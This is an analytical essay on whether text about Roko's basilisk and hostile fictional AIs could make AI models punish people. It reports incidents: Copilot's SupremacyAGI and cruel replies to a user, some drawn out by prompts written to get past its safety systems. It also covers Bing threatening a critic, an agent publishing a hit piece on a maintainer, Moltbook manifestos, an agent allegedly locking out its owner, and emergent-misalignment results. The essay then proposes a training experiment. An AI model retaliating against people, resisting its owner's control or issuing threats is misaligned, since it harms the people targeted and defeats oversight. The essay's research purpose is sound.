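Microsoft called the behaviour "an exploit, not a feature" and blocked the prompt within days. Davalos and Bass (2024), in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*, report a fuller statement about Copilot's disturbing replies that week, in which Microsoft blamed a small number of prompts that users had deliberately written to get past its safety systems. Colin Fraser, a data scientist who had received mixed messages from Copilot about suicide, denied using any trick. His conversation had nothing to do with SupremacyAGI, where the false premise plainly was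 a trick. Microsoft's explanation convincingly accounts for how users got the SupremacyAGI replies, but not for where the drones and the torture came from. The model presumably drew on its training text, but it is impossible to tell from the replies which part.

In another exchange that week, a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder asked Copilot to avoid emojis because they caused "extreme pain". Copilot used one, apologised, used three more and then wrote that it did not care whether the user lived or died. Windows Central treats this as part of the SupremacyAGI episode, but the chatbot calls itself Copilot in the reply that Davalos and Bass quote. A process that Understanding AI calls persona drift could explain the escalation. A model predicts its next words from the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. Once Copilot had used an emoji against the user's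 request, it became more likely to write what a character who enjoyed tormenting the user would say. Its replies were cruel, but it was not punishing the user for refusing to serve it.

### Retaliation by Bing and by a coding agent

A year earlier, Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened a critic without anyone telling it that it ruled the world. Marvin von Hagen had published the chatbot's rules on Twitter. In Zvi Mowshowitz's account in *AI #1*, Bing called von Hagen a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality", asked him not to hack it again and told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you". According to a headline in the *‘Bing Sydney AI’ directory*, a collection of links about the chatbot, Bing had named two human enemies and made plans for revenge.

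Bing was retaliating for something von Hagen had done, whereas the basilisk punishes people for failing to help it. An AI that treats a person as a threat to itself is closer to HAL. Another user argued with Bing after asking where the second *Avatar* film was showing. Bing insisted that the year was 2022 and told the user, "You have not been a good user." This is closer to demanding obedience, though the only punishment was a scolding.

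Bing's most quoted remarks about power are weaker evidence, because a journalist had more or less prompted it for dark wishes. It said it wanted to make its own rules and "destroy whatever I want", but according to Fortune (2023), the journalist had just asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden and repressed part of a person.

In February 2026 an AI agent went beyond threats and published an attack on a person. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting software matplotlib, had turned down a code change from an account that appeared to belong to an agent (Willison, 2026). The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused him of prejudice. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh accepts that a person might have prompted the attack, or might have written an instruction to retaliate into the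 agent's "soul document", the file that sets its personality. According to Slashdot, he put the chance that a human was posing as the AI at 5 per cent. He thought it most likely that the soul document "was primed for drama" and that the agent then acted by itself.

In this case, an agent punished a real person. Shambaugh had refused to accept its work, which one could loosely call a failure to cooperate with an AI. But the agent attacked him over a rejection that had already happened, and the accounts mention no demand that he or anyone else serve it. It behaved like an angry contributor to a software project, a type of person who appears often enough in the web text used to train models.

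### The manifestos on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026 for AI agents only, with humans invited to watch. Within days the agents' posts included a religion about crustaceans and several manifestos against humanity. An agent named "evil" posted the most notorious manifesto, "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE". The Standard reports that agents in hostile posts described humans as "made of rot and greed" and complained that people had used AIs as slaves, and that the manifesto called AIs "the new gods". According to nextpit, the manifesto set out a four-step plan for "total human extinction".

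The manifesto lacks the incentive at the centre of Roko's argument, because a plan to kill everyone gives nobody a reason to help the AI. Its contempt for humans is much more like AM's. Tech Brew (2026) argued that any version of Moltbook would probably have produced such a manifesto, given how much people love stories about robots taking over. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a similar point in Huamani's (2026) article *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*. He said that an agent told to post on Moltbook will write something like a Reddit comment with familiar science-fiction ideas about AI.

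An AI may not have written the manifesto. The security researcher Gal Nagli found that he could pose as any agent and edit any post, and said that nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or a person. The site claimed more than 1.6 million agents, but its database listed only about 17,000 human owners, and Nagli had used his own agent to register a million accounts. *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook* (Brown, 2026) reports that two viral posts about secret communication between AIs came from agents whose owners were marketing messaging apps, and that a third post may never have existed. These were not the "Total Purge" post, but they show that a screenshot from the site is weak evidence of AI behavior.

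Even when an agent did write a post, its owner had usually described its character beforehand. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules in text files, the best known of which is SOUL.md. An owner who names an agent "evil" has probably written instructions to match. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* draws the same conclusion about an agent that talked like a pirate.

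The files don't fully explain what agents do, so a hostile post is poor evidence of what the agent's owner asked for. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that their behaviour matched their declared personalities only weakly, and less as they interacted more. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes research in which the SOUL.md file mostly determined what an agent did, but adds that some agents can rewrite the file.

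Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human influence from independent activity using the timing of posts. Agents on Moltbook normally wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, but a person can prompt one at any moment. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap, so a perfectly regular agent scores 0. Li counted scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as signs of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were classed as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced.

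The first agent to post anti-human material had a timing score of 0.881, between the two groups, which does not show who was behind it. Li relies instead on a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Anti-human material fell from 0.43 per cent of posts before the shutdown to 0.06 per cent afterwards, the largest fall among the six themes Li studied. Li infers that people had been keeping the anti-human posts going.

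That is plausible, but a fashion could also have passed, and more than 37,000 new agents began posting in the later part of the study. Li's account of the restart is also inconsistent. One passage says irregular, human-run agents came back first, and another says the regular agents resumed before human operators returned. The clearest sign of human involvement is a set of 118 identical posts that traded votes under the slogan "No more humans". They look like spam, and all came from accounts that posted at extremely irregular times.

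Astral Codex Ten suggests that it is more useful to ask whether anything on Moltbook affected what the agents did elsewhere than whether they meant what they wrote. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #68* repeats one such story. An agent with the goal of saving the environment allegedly pestered other agents with advice, then locked its owner out of every account when the owner tried to stop it. A reader asked whether there was any convincing evidence that this had happened. If it did, the agent was resisting interference, as HAL does. *MoltNet* found that agents quarrelling on the forum itself rarely escalated and usually stopped replying.

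### Models that narrow training has made malicious

In all these cases a prompt, a grievance or a personality file may have produced the hostility. Experiments on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow task, mostly avoid this problem. Quanta Magazine (2025) points out that the extra training data in the insecure-code experiment contained nothing about AI enslaving humans. The researchers then asked neutral, open-ended questions. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original never did.

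When the researchers asked it for a wish, the model wrote that it wanted to destroy the world and wipe out humanity. It chose dinner guests including Hitler and Himmler. Asked about inspiring AIs from science fiction, it named systems such as Skynet, and Futurism reports that it also admired AM. Of the famous fictional AIs, AM is probably the most like the basilisk, although it does not torment people to make anyone help it. The question was also limited to science fiction, which makes a model less likely to name a thought experiment that began on a forum.

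The 20 per cent figure covers misaligned answers of every kind. There appears to be no published figure for how often these models named Skynet or AM. There also appears to be none for which people they would punish, so nobody can say whether they would single out those who had refused to help an AI.

Later research suggests that the training brings out a generally villainous character. Marks and colleagues describe a feature inside GPT-4o that strongly controls this kind of misbehaviour and is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that researchers extracted a single internal pattern from one misaligned model. Adding it to a normal model made up to 50 per cent of that model's answers misaligned. Removing it from other misaligned models, including some trained on different data,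 reduced their misbehaviour by 78 to 90 per cent. Because the pattern affects models trained on different data, it is unlikely to contain anything as specific as Roko's rule.

### No known unprompted case

No published case appears to show a chatbot raising Roko's basilisk unprompted and threatening someone in its name. The AI in *Roko's Basilisk and Technological Theology* discussed it only because the user mentioned it first. The closest thing to an unprompted case is Claude's answer about paperclips, which required a planted thought and involved a different thought experiment.

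This absence is only moderate evidence, because most chatbot conversations are private and a model could follow Roko's rule without mentioning the basilisk. But people eagerly shared the SupremacyAGI replies, and a chatbot that announced it was Roko's basilisk would surely have attracted as much attention.

### A test that would isolate the basilisk

More screenshots would not settle the question, because the models in them were probably all trained on text about hell, Skynet and the basilisk. The training experiments on AI discourse suggest a better method: training models on data that differ in only one part. The simplest version uses four models.

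| Model | Extra training text | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Basilisk | Roko's argument and popular retellings, without the objections | – |
| Refutation | Texts that describe the basilisk equally often and argue against it | That any mention has the same effect |
| Villain | Texts about AM, Skynet and similar AIs | That any hostile AI has the same effect |
| Neutral | Texts on unrelated subjects | That extra training alone causes the change |

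The researchers would first remove pages about the basilisk from the shared training data so that the neutral model isn't trained on them. The four sets of text should match in length and style. If the basilisk model were trained on essays and the villain model on short stories, a difference between the models might come from the form of the texts, so the villain texts should include essays about AM as well as fiction.

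The amount of text matters too. One set of models could be trained on about 3 million tokens about the basilisk, its estimated natural share of a 500-billion-token run, spread throughout pretraining. Another set could get a thousand times as much. The smaller amount would show what the web probably does to a model, and the larger amount would show whether such text can have this effect at all.

Each model would then play an AI with some power over people, such as deciding who receives a grant. The instructions would not mention the basilisk or encourage cruelty. Some applicants would have known about the project to build the AI and refused to help, some would have helped, and others would never have heard of it. Under Roko's rule, only those who knew and refused would be treated harshly. Suppose the basilisk model punished 12 per cent of them and 2 per cent of those who had never heard of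 the project, while the villain model punished 7 per cent of each group. If the two groups were the same size, both models would be equally harsh overall, but only the basilisk model would have followed Roko's rule.

The researchers should record what the models do, since a model's behaviour can change without the change showing in its stated opinions. Small effects would take many trials to detect. If the neutral model punished people 1 per cent of the time and the basilisk model 2 per cent, each would need about 2,300 trials for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Extra trials cannot correct for chance differences between training runs, so the researchers would also have to train several copies of each model, which Tice and colleagues could not afford to do.

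They would run the whole test before post-training, using a short script to set up the AI character. They would then give every model the same post-training and repeat the test. If the basilisk model followed Roko's rule more often than the others at first but not afterwards, the sceptics would be right about finished assistants. If the difference survived, developers would have a reason to look at this text in particular. If the refutation model behaved just like the basilisk model, arguing against Roko would offer no protection.

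In a further version, based on the work on emergent misalignment, the researchers could train all four models on insecure code, then ask each which AIs it admired and whom it would punish. Training text about punishment may never influence a well-behaved assistant's answers, so the main test could miss an effect that appears only after something else has made the model malicious.
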